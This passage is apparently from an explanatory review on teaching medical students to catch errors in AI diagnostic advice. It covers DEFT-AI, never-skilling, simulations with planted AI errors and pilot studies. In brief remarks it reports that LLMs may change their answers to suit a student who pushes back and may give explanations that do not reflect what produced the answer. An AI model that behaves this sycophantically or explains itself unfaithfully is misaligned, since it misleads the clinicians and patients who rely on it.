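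2. **Evidence.** The student gives evidence for and against the diagnosis, and explains what they know about the tool's limitations and the evidence supporting its use. The teacher may ask for the case again without AI, to see whether the student can reason independently.
3. **Feedback.** The student says what they missed, both in the medicine and in their use of AI. The teacher then responds to that self-assessment.
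4. **Teaching.** The teacher fills gaps in the student's knowledge and advises on how to use AI next time.

The tool ran by itself inside the chest-pain patient's record, so the teacher could replace the questions about typing with one about which entries the tool had read. The second step tests the student's plan hardest. Evidence against a harmless cause would include the woman's age, the missing troponin result and the possibility of pericarditis. The student may also not know whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like her. During feedback, the student might realise that they stopped considering the heart as soon as pressing on her chest reproduced the pain. The teacher could then explain why one normal ECG is not enough to rule out a heart problem.

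The last step also covers how to divide work with an AI. "Centaurs" give some parts of a task to the AI and keep the critical judgements for themselves, while "cyborgs" involve the AI throughout and repeatedly revise what it produces. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur approach for high-risk or uncertain tasks and the cyborg approach for well-defined, low-risk ones. Deciding whether the woman can go home is a high-risk task, so the student should examine her, read the tracing and form a plan without the AI. The student could still ask an AI to find the relevant guideline, and then check it. The cyborg approach could be used to plan an evening's revision on chest pain.

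The University of British Columbia (UBC) Faculty of Medicine (2026) has adapted DEFT-AI into a self-check for students. They begin with their own differential diagnosis "before AI" and later ask themselves whether they could defend their conclusion aloud to a supervisor. The same guidance limits AI to study support without real patient cases. Taken literally, this means students can practise disagreeing with AI only on invented cases.

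UBC's version makes explicit when students should state their own reasoning, which the summary of DEFT-AI leaves uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DEFT-AI as requiring trainees to state their reasoning before they see the AI's, but in the summary the teacher asks about it after the student has consulted the AI. By then, the student may no longer be able to separate their first thoughts from the AI's suggestions. Stating their reasoning first would avoid this problem, and Xu and colleagues found some support for this order in their experiments with skin photographs.

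### Settling who is right

In both SEED and DEFT-AI, the teacher asks for the student's reasoning before discussing the AI's, and the clinician remains responsible for the decision. SEED focuses more on the patient, including her preferences, the consequences of each plan and the follow-up, while DEFT-AI focuses more on how the student used the AI and what they should learn next. A teacher could use DEFT-AI to find out how the student reached a decision, then finish with SEED's questions about carrying it out.

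Neither method includes a rule for settling who is right. Heslin wants the discussion to reduce the feeling that one assessment must be superior, which may help a nervous student speak up. But whether the woman has a dangerous heart condition is a matter of fact. Abdulnour and colleagues come closer by advising clinicians to compare the AI's suggestion with independent evidence, such as a guideline or an expert's opinion. For chest pain that might come from the heart, that evidence generally supports measuring troponin. The team could do this in the emergency department, repeat the test if necessary, and then decide about admission. The student would therefore be wrong to send her home immediately, and the tool could also be wrong that she needs to be admitted.

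Even if the student and the tool gave the same estimate of her risk, they might still disagree about what to do. Let *p* be the probability that she has a serious heart problem, H the harm of sending her home with one, and C the harm of admitting her without one. If admission prevents the harm H, it is the better choice when *p*H is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which is the same as *p* being greater than C ÷ (C + H). As an invented example, suppose the tool sets H at 99 times C and the student sets it at 49 times C. The tool would recommend admission above a 1% risk, and the student above 2%. If both estimated this woman's risk at 1.5%, they would disagree without either having misjudged the evidence. The teacher's next question depends on whether they disagree about *p* or about the harms. A troponin result can change *p*, but the balance between H and C calls for a discussion of harms, including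 what the patient wants.

Heslin's second case shows why an AI's risk figure may not be enough to choose between treatments. A resident plans to treat a 68-year-old man's pneumonia with antibiotic tablets at home. An imaging AI recommends admission for intravenous antibiotics, giving a 23% probability that treatment at home will fail. To compare the two plans, the resident also needs the probability that treatment in hospital will fail. If that were 20%, admission would lower the risk of failure by only 3 percentage points, but if it were 5%, admission would lower the risk by 18 points.

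One patient's outcome is also poor evidence of whether the student or the AI was right. If the chest-pain patient's risk were 2%, 49 out of 50 students who sent such a patient home would see nothing go wrong. In a simulation, the teacher can decide in advance whether the patient's second troponin is raised, but should still judge the decision by what the student knew when making it.

Heslin also suggests asking the AI why its recommendation differs from the student's, as one might question a colleague. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) includes asking the AI to explain its reasoning in its short guide to DEFT-AI. The tests by Bolla, Lopez and their colleagues suggest caution when the AI is an LLM, because its explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, and it may change the answer to suit the student. A list of the information the risk tool used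 would be more helpful, because the student could compare it with the record.

### Catching, explaining and correcting errors

SEED and DEFT-AI guide a conversation about one case. *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, is about the order in which students learn. According to Sketchy (2026), it recommends assessing whether students can catch, explain and correct errors in AI-generated reasoning before letting them collaborate with AI. Sketchy sells a diagnostic training program and cites the recommendation in support of it.

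In the Lahore case, a student would catch an error by noticing that the record contains no electromyogram. They would explain what is wrong with the diagnosis by saying why ALS fits the drooping eyelids and the antibodies badly, and correct it by putting myasthenia first and proposing a way to confirm it. A student who only flags the missing electromyogram has not yet shown that they could reach a better diagnosis.

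The argument for this order starts from how doctors train. Developments Today reports that Ke and colleagues see medical competence as built in stages, with students learning to gather evidence, weigh uncertainty and justify decisions before they practise independently. If an AI does this work too early, students could look efficient without developing judgement. Ke and colleagues call this never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. Deskilling is the loss of a skill already held.

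According to Sketchy's summary of the commentary, AI can now carry out the whole path from diagnosis to treatment, whereas earlier tools changed clinicians' mental work without removing it, since someone still had to interpret the scan. This responds to a possible objection that people had the same fears about calculators and scanners. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports the same worry that students may never develop critical thinking, and lists three ways Ke's team thinks this "never-skilling" could happen. Students may never learn to reason because the AI supplies the answers, may not know when to verify an answer, or may stop monitoring their own thinking and noticing when they are uncertain.

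The argument does not apply equally to every use of AI. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat distinguishes a system that gives a diagnosis from one that asks questions and gives feedback, and says the second kind may support reasoning. Monnerat relies on learning theory and early warning signs, cautions that direct evidence of cause and effect in trainees is lacking, and does not claim that research has shown widespread never-skilling in medical education.

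Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, object to fixed stages that apply to a whole class. A third-year student might be ready to check an AI's reasoning about chest pain but not about myasthenia. They propose choosing how to use AI separately for each task:

- **Substitute:** the AI does a task that the learner lacks the knowledge to do or check.
- **Aid:** the AI supports a learner who still does the reasoning.
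- **Complement:** the AI extends the abilities of someone who is already competent.
- **Non-negotiable:** a human expert helps instead of an AI, because the task needs human judgement or because handing it over would cost too much learning.

Sorting tasks this way is more flexible, but students may not be able to do it themselves. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95–98% overestimated their performance. In another study, 80 student teams in realistic simulations reported confidence levels from 71% to 86%, while teachers rated their diagnostic accuracy from 23% to 74%. A teacher who has watched the student work is therefore better placed to choose. These results are also a reason for teachers not to rely on SEED's question about confidence without asking what evidence would change the student's mind.

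Other educators propose similar exercises. Liu and colleagues suggest giving students a case with an AI-generated differential diagnosis that includes diseases that seem plausible but are inconsistent with how the body works. *From authoring to editing* proposes that students learn to find and correct errors in AI-written clinical notes before their main hospital placements, then practise during them. *The Real Risk*, a post by an educator at Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine, describes a rule already in use for residents, who must write notes by hand for six months and pass a review before using AI to write them. The educator doubts that six months is long enough.

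If every exercise contains an error, students could learn to reject the AI's advice whenever they find a flaw. In the chest-pain case, a student looking for a flaw would find that the tool's reasoning left out the tenderness, and might then reject its sensible advice to measure troponin. Students also need cases where the AI's answer is sound, and cases where its reasoning is poor but its recommendation is right.

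### Objections to the methods

All these methods assume that students diagnose better when they reflect on their reasoning. Heslin cites a 2008 paper by Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte on reflective practice and diagnostic accuracy, but it predates LLMs, so it cannot show that reflection helps a student who has just read a persuasive wrong answer. Physicians in the trial by Sakamoto and colleagues did no better when they had to judge whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, a review of 28 studies, notes that an AI could either prompt a learner to check an answer or reinforce one that already seemed plausible. The studies rarely measured either effect directly.

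Abdulnour and colleagues can reply that their method combines reflection with teaching, which is its final step. They also treat strong foundational knowledge as essential for using AI well. This partly answers the objection, since a supervisor can tell students about troponin when reflection would not reveal the gap in their knowledge, but it makes the method depend heavily on the supervisor.

Supervisors may know less about AI than their students do, a concern that *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises. UMass Chan Medical School's *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education* has teachers consider how to supervise a learner who is enthusiastic about AI when the teachers themselves are uncomfortable with it. Heslin proposes compulsory training on the hospital's AI systems and plain summaries of what each can do. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) says educators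 will need to accept learning alongside students who have more experience with AI.

Abdulnour and colleagues also argue that most teachers cannot fully evaluate an AI tool and should concentrate on checking its output. This is persuasive for the chest-pain patient, because a supervisor who knows when to measure troponin can judge the recommendation without knowing how the software works. It is less persuasive when the case lies outside the supervisor's expertise. Even the most experienced doctors in the Swedish ear study became less accurate when the AI was wrong, so a supervisor who sees the AI's answer first could be misled along with the student. Supervisors could protect themselves by forming their own view before looking at the AI's answer.

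The most practical objection is lack of time. Heslin proposes "micro-debriefing" of two to three minutes, and brief reflections on notable cases at the end of a shift. Asking all 12 of SEED's example questions in three minutes would leave 15 seconds for each question and answer, so a supervisor has to choose among them. For the woman with chest pain, the best question may be what would change the student's mind, because the answer, a raised troponin, also identifies the next test to order.

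Some teaching can take place away from the ward. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for residents on appraising AI answers, held within an existing journal club to avoid adding to the timetable. *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education* also recommends short sessions, along with a checklist for students to use when comparing an AI's answer with guidelines, looking for errors and omissions, and asking whether the answer fits the patient. These suggestions make the teaching easier to schedule, but a three-minute conversation may not teach as much as a full debriefing. A simulation allows time for both the decision and a longer discussion, with no other patients waiting.

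## How to build a simulation session around a faulty AI answer

To use that time well, a teacher has to write the patient's case, decide what information the AI receives, and plan what happens after each decision a student might make. The case below is an invented example that nobody has tried on students. A school would need its own specialists to check it before using it.

### An illustrative case of chest pain

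A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the lining of the body's main artery that lets blood force its way between the layers of the artery's wall. The AI ranks a heart attack first and dissection third, and advises anticoagulation (drugs that stop blood from clotting). That is normal treatment for a heart attack, but *Can FoCUS Speed Up the Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* warns that these drugs may worsen the bleeding from a dissection and make death more likely.

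A heart attack is a sensible first guess. *A Novel Tool for Distinguishing Type A Acute Aortic Syndrome* reports that about 200 in 100,000 people have a heart attack each year, while 3 to 16 have an acute aortic syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes dissection. Doctors make the same mistake as this AI. *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* cites a meta-analysis in which doctors had misdiagnosed 562 of 1,663 dissections, most often as acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. In *A Type A Aortic Dissection Mimicking an Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a case report, doctors first gave this diagnosis to a 54-year-old man with sudden chest pain, an abnormal ECG and a murmur.

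The AI in the exercise receives only the first row of this table.

| Where the information is | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Triage note and test results | Central chest pain for one hour, with sweating. Known high blood pressure. Right-arm pressure 152/66. Minor changes on the heart tracing and a slightly raised troponin. |
| The patient's answers | The pain began in an instant, felt like tearing and spread between his shoulder blades. No doctor has ever mentioned a heart murmur. |
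| Examination | Left-arm pressure 116/60. A soft murmur between heartbeats, which suggests that the valve at the start of the aorta is leaking. |

An actor can play the patient but cannot produce the findings in the last row, so the teacher supplies them, each only if the student checks for it. When the student puts a cuff on the left arm, the teacher hands over a card with the reading. When the student listens to the chest, the teacher plays a recording of the murmur. The patient's remark about murmurs matters because a murmur he'd had for years would be weaker evidence.

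The teacher can check these findings against a guideline. As Ferrante, Bacallao and colleagues explain in *Commentary on the 2024 European Society of Cardiology Guidelines*, the society recommends an early CT scan and a risk score for dissection that covers high-risk conditions, features of the pain and features of the examination. Each group adds one point if the patient has at least one of its features. This patient's triage note scores 0. The sudden, tearing pain adds one point, and either the unequal pressures or the new murmur adds another, so a student who measured only one arm can still score the second point by hearing the murmur. A total of 2 or 3 marks high risk, so the student should withhold the anticoagulant and ask for an urgent scan.

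### What the AI replies and what follows

The student will probably question the AI, so the teacher needs to prepare its replies too.

| What the student enters | What the AI returns | Reason for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the evidence | The sweating, the tracing and the troponin, all quoted correctly | Rereading the record will not expose the problem. |
| A question about what would separate a heart attack from a dissection | Unequal arm pressures, a new murmur and a CT scan | A good question sends the student back to the patient. |
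| An objection without new evidence | The same ranking | The student can't get the right answer just by pushing. |
| The examination findings | Dissection first, with advice to withhold anticoagulation and scan | The student sees that the AI lacked information. |
| Anything else | A statement that the information entered doesn't settle the question | The teacher doesn't have to improvise. |

Some real models would give way to the unsupported objection, as the tests of sycophancy showed, and the teacher should mention this afterwards.

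A colleague playing the nurse reads back whatever the student orders and asks whether to go ahead. If the student confirms the anticoagulant, the patient feels faint, his blood pressure falls, and a senior doctor arrives, stops the drug and orders the scan. If the student withholds the drug and requests the scan, it shows the dissection and the student phones the surgeons. If the student rejects the AI's advice but orders nothing, the patient also deteriorates, because the dissection is still undiagnosed.

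In reality, the patient might not worsen for hours. In *Simulation-based education*, a debate article based largely on their long experience of teaching with simulation, Alinier and Oriot (2022) advise teachers to discuss any such speeding-up in the debriefing. Otherwise a student could leave believing that an anticoagulant makes a patient with dissection collapse within five minutes. They also want teachers to warn students, especially junior ones, if the patient may die. In this case the patient survives on every branch, since his death would add distress without making the lesson clearer.

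### Choosing the error

The AI's mistake in this case comes from missing input. With small changes, instructors can use the same patient to give students practice with other kinds of planted error.

| Planted error | Version for this patient | What the student has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The AI receives neither the patient's description of the pain nor the examination findings. | Question and examine the patient. |
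| Invented fact | The AI reports equal pressures in both arms, although the record holds only one reading. | Compare the answer with the record. |
| Wrong inference | The AI receives both pressures but blames the difference on a badly fitted cuff. | Measure again and explain why the argument fails. |
| Omitted diagnosis | The AI lists a heart attack, pericarditis and a blood clot in the lung, but not dissection. | Think of the missing disease. |

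The invented fact suits beginners because they can catch it without knowing much medicine. The omitted diagnosis is the hardest to catch, since every statement on the screen may be true. Missing input works well for most students because it makes them check the AI's conclusion against the patient, which is where they can most clearly add to the AI's work.

Each case should contain only one planted error. If the AI invented equal arm blood pressures and also left out aortic dissection, a teacher could not tell whether a student who accepted the diagnosis of a heart attack had failed to read the record or had never thought of dissection.

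An AI system can also do harm without giving advice that anyone could question. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (Hayes, 2026) describes systems that carry out a chain of steps, such as choosing a scan protocol and filling in a report template, before a person looks at the result. These systems remove the natural pauses in which people check the work. Hayes proposes fault injection, in which teachers put predefined misconfigurations into a simulated workflow. Students must then detect the fault, question the output, correct it and document what they did.

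In one of Hayes's examples of good practice, a CT scanner presets the parameters for a scan of the lung arteries, and the radiographer notices that the patient's kidneys work poorly and reduces the dose of contrast dye. A teacher could reproduce this fault with a preset dose that isn't adjusted for the kidney result. In the dissection case, the AI could place the anticoagulant on the drug chart, ready for signature, instead of recommending it. The student would then have to notice the order and cancel it.

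Hayes offers no data and founded and runs the company Virtual Medical Coaching, so the proposal still needs an independent test. The Berlin experiments do support varying the type of fault, because students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at rejecting false diagnoses.

### Why the AI has to be right in other cases

If the AI is wrong in all four cases of a session, students can avoid bad advice by rejecting every answer without reading it, and the next group will soon hear how to do the same. If the AI is wrong in only one case, students who do this will also reject three sound answers. A session full of errors may also put students off AI altogether. Hayes cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people wrongly avoided algorithms after seeing them err.

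Students can exploit a fixed number of errors too. If they know that every session contains exactly one, those who find it in the second case have no reason to check the third and fourth. Leaving the errors to chance works poorly in a short session, because if each of the four answers had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, about 32% of groups would never meet an error. A teacher can avoid both problems by planting one error in some sessions and two in others, and by changing which cases contain them.

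The dissection case is best paired with a man who is having a heart attack and has the same triage note and test results. The AI receives the same information and gives the same answer, which is now correct. This man's pain built up over several minutes and feels like a weight, his blood pressure is the same in both arms, and he has no murmur. His history has to differ as well as his examination because some people with a dissection have equal arm pressures. A student who always trusts the AI will miss the dissection, while one who has learned to distrust it may miss the heart attack. Students should see both men before the debriefing, so that nobody has told them about the dissection when they meet the man with the heart attack.

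### The Macquarie method

In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia kept the patient the same and changed the AI's answer. They gave 34 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine short cases, each with a chest X-ray. For every X-ray, the researchers wrote two sets of findings and presented them as an AI's. The correct set pointed to the true diagnosis, while the incorrect set left out the relevant findings and listed plausible ones that were not there. Each student saw three cases with correct findings, three with incorrect findings, and three with a message that decision support was unavailable. Cases were assigned to these conditions at random.

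| | No AI | Correct AI findings | Incorrect AI findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' diagnostic accuracy | 60% | 81% | 49% |

The published report gives no statistical test. With only 102 decisions in each condition, chance could explain the 11-point drop with incorrect findings, though the drop is consistent with the larger experiments described earlier. Students averaged 65% across the six cases with AI findings, slightly better than without the AI, and half of those findings were incorrect.

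Teachers can borrow from this method, in which a specialist radiologist checked both the cases and the reference diagnoses. For the dissection case, a specialist should also confirm that a heart attack is a reasonable diagnosis from the triage note alone, and check every reply the AI might give.

The cases without AI help show whether students know enough for the exercise. Macquarie had already taught its students to recognise these conditions on X-rays, and they got 60% right without AI, which left plenty of room for wrong advice to lower their scores. A teacher could try the dissection case on a few students without the AI. If hardly any of them suspected a dissection, wrong advice could do little to worsen their answers, and the class would need teaching about the aorta before the lesson on AI.

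Lyell and colleagues also separate the information a clinician receives from the decision that follows and the resulting treatment. A simulation has no real patient whose health could change, but it can record both the diagnosis and the intended treatment. In a chest pain case, a student who writes "heart attack" but holds back the anticoagulant until someone has measured the blood pressure in the other arm acts much more safely than one who writes "possible dissection" and signs the anticoagulant order anyway.

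The Macquarie students recorded a provisional diagnosis before they saw the X-ray and the AI's findings, which appeared together, so either could have changed a student's mind. To apply the commit-first rule more strictly, a teacher can let students question and examine the man with chest pain freely, have them record a diagnosis and their reasons, and only then show them the AI's answer. Students can return to the patient afterwards. The teacher will know whether each student measured the blood pressure in the second arm before seeing the AI's answer, because of it, or not at all.

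### A script or a live system, and whether to warn students

With a prepared answer, every student sees the same error, which a specialist has approved. But the Macquarie researchers only had to display findings, and their students could not question the supposed AI. A live LLM would give more realistic practice in questioning, but it might diagnose the dissection at once, leaving students no error to find, or invent a finding that the teacher had not planned. For a first session, the safer compromise is a fixed answer, with a colleague choosing among prepared replies to the students' questions. After the debriefing, students could give a live system the same invented patient and compare its behaviour with the script.

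Lyell and colleagues told their students that the AI had occasionally been incorrect and that they should always double-check it. A teacher can give a similar warning without revealing how many answers are wrong or which ones. The warning makes the exercise fairer, but it also makes students more wary.

Planting an error in a later class without a fresh warning would be a more realistic test, but harder to justify. Alinier and Oriot describe a similar problem with actors who pose as patients in clinics without the staff knowing. A clinician may have consented months earlier, perhaps in an employment contract, and still feel betrayed on finding out. A school that planted errors this way could ask students for permission at the start of the year, remind them of it from time to time, and tell them about each error the same day.

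### What happens when a senior doctor believes the AI

In the simplest version of the case, a student can ignore the AI without offending anyone. But on a ward, a senior doctor may already have read the AI's answer and asked for the anticoagulant. Researchers have studied a similar problem in simulations where a senior gives a wrong order and a junior has to object.

In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. They then assisted at a simulated operation, where the surgeon told them to cut without burning. Beforehand, the researchers had randomly assigned students to hear either encouraging remarks, such as that their opinion was important, or instructions to do as the surgeon said and save questions for next time. Of the encouraged students, 82% questioned the order and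 did not cut, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones.

A senior's manner may matter less when the manners being compared differ less or the juniors have more experience. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had a senior anaesthetist make wrong decisions while behaving either hierarchically or inclusively, and found no significant difference in how likely residents were to speak up. Still, a teacher running the dissection case does no harm by telling students that questions are welcome.

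Students who recognise an error may still not challenge it. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students assisted a doctor, played by an actor, who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level fell. According to the researchers, all the students realised that the patient was in danger, but only 64% challenged the doctor directly. Those who never did so read the oxygen level aloud about five times, compared with about three for those who did. Some backed off once the doctor said he was ultimately responsible for what happened. Half the students had written a week earlier about how obedience can cause medical errors and how they would prevent one, but this made no difference.

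The evidence that training helps is mixed:

- Tsai, Issenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming medical students' speaking-up behaviors in medical errors*, gave 146 medical students a simulation, a personal debriefing and a second simulation. Only about 44% raised a concern in the first. Afterwards, students spoke more directly and felt more confident, but the study had no untrained group.
- In *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), the scores of 22 trainees rose over four simulations in a week. A randomly chosen half also had a teaching session on speaking up, which did not improve their scores further. Every trainee did the simulations, so their effect has no comparison either.
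- *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* describes a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists. Those who took a 50-minute workshop before the test scenario did no better than those who took it afterwards.
- Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018), in *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment*, found no overall difference between trained and untrained maternity nurses in a randomised trial.

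The two studies with a proper comparison group found no benefit, though their participants were qualified staff with settled habits. The improvement among students and trainees could be real, or they may have learned to expect a senior's mistake once they had seen one. A session full of AI errors would have the same weakness.

An AI is only partly comparable to a senior doctor. The anaesthetists' most common reasons for keeping quiet included fear of repercussions, familiarity with the other person, respect for experience, and uncertainty about whether there was a problem. An AI system can't take offence or write a bad reference, but uncertainty remains and is probably the main obstacle for a student who doesn't know how a dissection presents. Speaking-up training teaches people to voice a concern they already have, but in the dissection case the student must first find a reason for concern.

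An AI may also seem more authoritative because an institution installed it. Hayes argues that a system's apparent authority grows the more deeply it is built into the workflow, although no experiment in the paper tests this. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, offers a plausible example. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI tools that help US hospitals meet a national quality measure. The measure requires certain tests and treatments within strict time limits, and missing one can make the whole case count as a failure. A junior doctor who dismisses such a tool's prompt to give a large volume of fluid may feel that they are defying hospital policy as well as a computer, even when the fluid would harm the patient.

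A second version of the chest-pain case can combine the two problems. After the student has seen the AI's answer and written down a diagnosis, a colleague playing a senior doctor walks in, reads the screen and asks for the anticoagulant. The written diagnosis lets the teacher distinguish a student who missed the dissection from one who suspected it but kept quiet. If the student only mentions the low left-arm pressure, the senior acknowledges it and carries on, but agrees if the student asks to withhold the drug until after a scan.

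Students should do the first version individually, because in a group one student who measures both arms can hide that the other three accepted the AI's answer. Teamwork fits the second version better, provided everyone writes down a diagnosis before the discussion begins.

The first case can also be unhurried, so that students learn that urgency doesn't justify skipping the second arm. Untreated dissection kills 1–2% of patients per hour in the first two days, according to the case report on the 54-year-old man. At that rate, spending a minute on the second arm adds at most about 0.03 percentage points to the risk of death. Students can then try another case with a second patient waiting, although the effect of added pressure is hard to predict. In the experiment by Violato and colleagues, 17 of 20 respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor when a distressed relative was in the room,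 but only 6 of 20 did so without the relative. The researchers had expected the reverse. The relative's alarm may have prompted the students to speak up.

### Deceiving students fairly

Planting an error deceives students, and they may resent it. Alinier and Oriot note that learners normally expect the people placed in a scenario to help them, so a colleague who misleads them can leave them feeling strongly that they were tricked. Students may feel the same about an AI that their teacher supplied.

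Alinier and Oriot consider deception acceptable when learners have agreed to take part in a realistic situation, the deception serves their learning, and a good debriefing follows. They recommend starting with a "fiction contract", in which students agree to treat the scenario seriously, respect each other and keep what happens confidential. Without revealing the dissection, the teacher can also warn students broadly that the cases may be difficult in ways they don't expect.

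A teacher doesn't need a false cover story and can say openly that the session is about working with AI. Violato and colleagues, by contrast, told their students that they were taking part in research on personality, because knowing the real purpose would have changed their behaviour. Afterwards they explained the deception, checked for discomfort and asked again for consent. A teacher should also end with an explanation, telling students that the teacher wrote the AI's answer and chose its mistake. The simulated system should have an invented name, so that nobody concludes that a real commercial product misses dissections.

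Students also need psychological safety, which means they can make a mistake or ask a question without fear of humiliation. *Psychological safety in health professions education* notes that simulation puts people's competence under close scrutiny even when it doesn't count towards a grade, and recommends clear goals, ground rules and a promise of confidentiality. Starting with a case in which the AI is right also helps, because students get used to the equipment before anything goes wrong. In the debriefing, the teacher can point out that doctors misdiagnosed about a third of the dissections in the meta-analysis, so that a student who followed the AI feels less need to defend the decision and can talk about the missing measurement.

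Finally, students may remember the AI's false statements as facts. Alinier and Oriot warn about negative learning from unrealistic simulations and note that junior learners may accept what they experience without questioning it. They give no figures for how often this happens, and a simulated AI answer could carry a different risk from an unrealistic mannequin.

The choice of error affects how much false content students might remember. In the original chest-pain case, the AI quotes the record accurately and teaches no false medicine. It goes wrong because it lacks the patient's description of the pain and the examination findings. An invented arm blood pressure does little harm if a student remembers it, because it concerns only one fictional man. But a student could apply a false general rule, such as a claim that heart attacks often cause unequal arm pressures, to a real patient. Teachers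 should therefore avoid planting false rules in sessions for beginners.

If the AI made a false claim, the teacher should state plainly that it was wrong, explain why, and have each student write down the correct version before leaving. Any handout should give the corrected reasoning and omit the AI's original answer, since a student revising from it months later might not remember which parts were planted.

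## Pilot courses, surveys and follow-up studies of students

Medical schools have begun to try parts of this teaching. Most of the published attempts are small or lack a comparison group. None of those described here had teachers plant errors in an AI's answers and then compare trained and untrained students on new cases. The results are more useful for seeing how students behave when they can use AI in class, and for judging when in a medical degree they should start.

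### A lecture followed by a case with a chatbot

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Robert Hayden and colleagues describe an exercise for second-year students who had not begun their main hospital placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case in a web application. They ranked their differential diagnosis, consulted a built-in chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

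Of the 185 students, 65 had a more accurate ranking after using the chatbot and 26 had a less accurate one. The other 94 did not change in accuracy. The overall gain was too large to attribute to chance, and the students who had done worst at first gained the most.

These figures can't show that the lecture helped, because students made both rankings after hearing it. Suppose 65 students had improved in a class without the lecture. If 50 others in that class had got worse, compared with 26 here, the lecture would seem to have protected students from bad advice. If only ten had got worse, it would seem to have done harm.

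The figures also can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. Every student looked at the case a second time, and some might have improved their rankings just by having more time. Part of the larger gain among weaker students would be expected even with a useless chatbot, because students who had left out the right diagnosis couldn't do worse the second time, and those who had already ranked it first couldn't do better.

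Hayden and colleagues see signs of automation bias in the influence ratings. Students whose accuracy improved or worsened rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers conclude that students "did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence". But the students rated how much the AI influenced them, not whether the influence helped. A student who dropped the right diagnosis because of the chatbot would be correct to call it influential. A better test would be to ask students, before revealing the diagnosis, whether they thought the AI had improved their list.

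Researchers would also need to know that the chatbot had favoured a wrong diagnosis and that the student had moved towards it before attributing the 26 declines to automation bias. Some students may have misread a good reply or changed their minds. A stronger version of the exercise would save every conversation and randomly assign students to hear the lecture before or after the case, and to take their second look with or without the chatbot.

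A pilot at Yale, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), tested how students responded to notes from an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. All 104 first-year students took an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a scored exam with clinical tasks at timed stations. Each student then wrote a note on one of their simulated patients. Forty-seven volunteers then received the AI's note on the same consultation and revised their own.

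The revised notes were about as good as the originals, except in the section stating the patient's main complaint. Fully acceptable entries there fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. For full marks, students had to state how long the symptom had lasted, but only eight of the AI's 47 notes included this in that section. Some students apparently shortened their own entries to match the AI's and dropped the duration. More than half the volunteers agreed that the AI's note had left out important details, so they may have noticed other omissions but missed this one.

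The researchers suggest that the notes changed little because students had to write their own first, which is the commit-first rule applied to note-writing. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no group saw the AI's note first. Although the researchers called the first version "human-only", students could use any resources to write it, and some may have used a chatbot. As in Hayden's exercise, the weakest students tended to gain. Nine of the 12 lowest-scoring notes improved, while eight of the 12 highest-scoring notes declined. Some of this would probably have happened even if students had revised their notes without the AI.

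### Student teams with and without ChatGPT

Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, ran a trauma simulation in Finland for 41 final-year students in eight existing teams. Four randomly chosen teams could consult the free version of ChatGPT-4o mini on a laptop, and the other four served as a comparison group without it. Each team worked through 18 tasks using mannequins and simple models. Nobody taught the students how to use ChatGPT, and all four teams with access chose to write to it in Finnish.

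Every team got 14 of the tasks right. The remaining four went as follows.

| Task | Teams right without ChatGPT | Teams right with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| List what each compartment of the lower leg contains | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Describe how surgeons fix a broken shinbone with a nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Name and rank the common complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs the chest opened | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

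Over all 18 tasks, teams with ChatGPT gave 60 right answers out of 72, compared with 67 for teams without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.06), but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT did no harm, because with only four teams per group, a rank-based test can reach significance only if every team in one group outscores every team in the other.

On each task, the four ChatGPT teams were either all right or all wrong, while the other teams split on three tasks. Teams that took their answers from the same source would produce this pattern. However, the researchers did not save the conversations, so it is unknown whether the wrong answers came from ChatGPT or the students. The researchers did observe several factual mistakes in ChatGPT's Finnish replies, and the students also reported inaccuracies.

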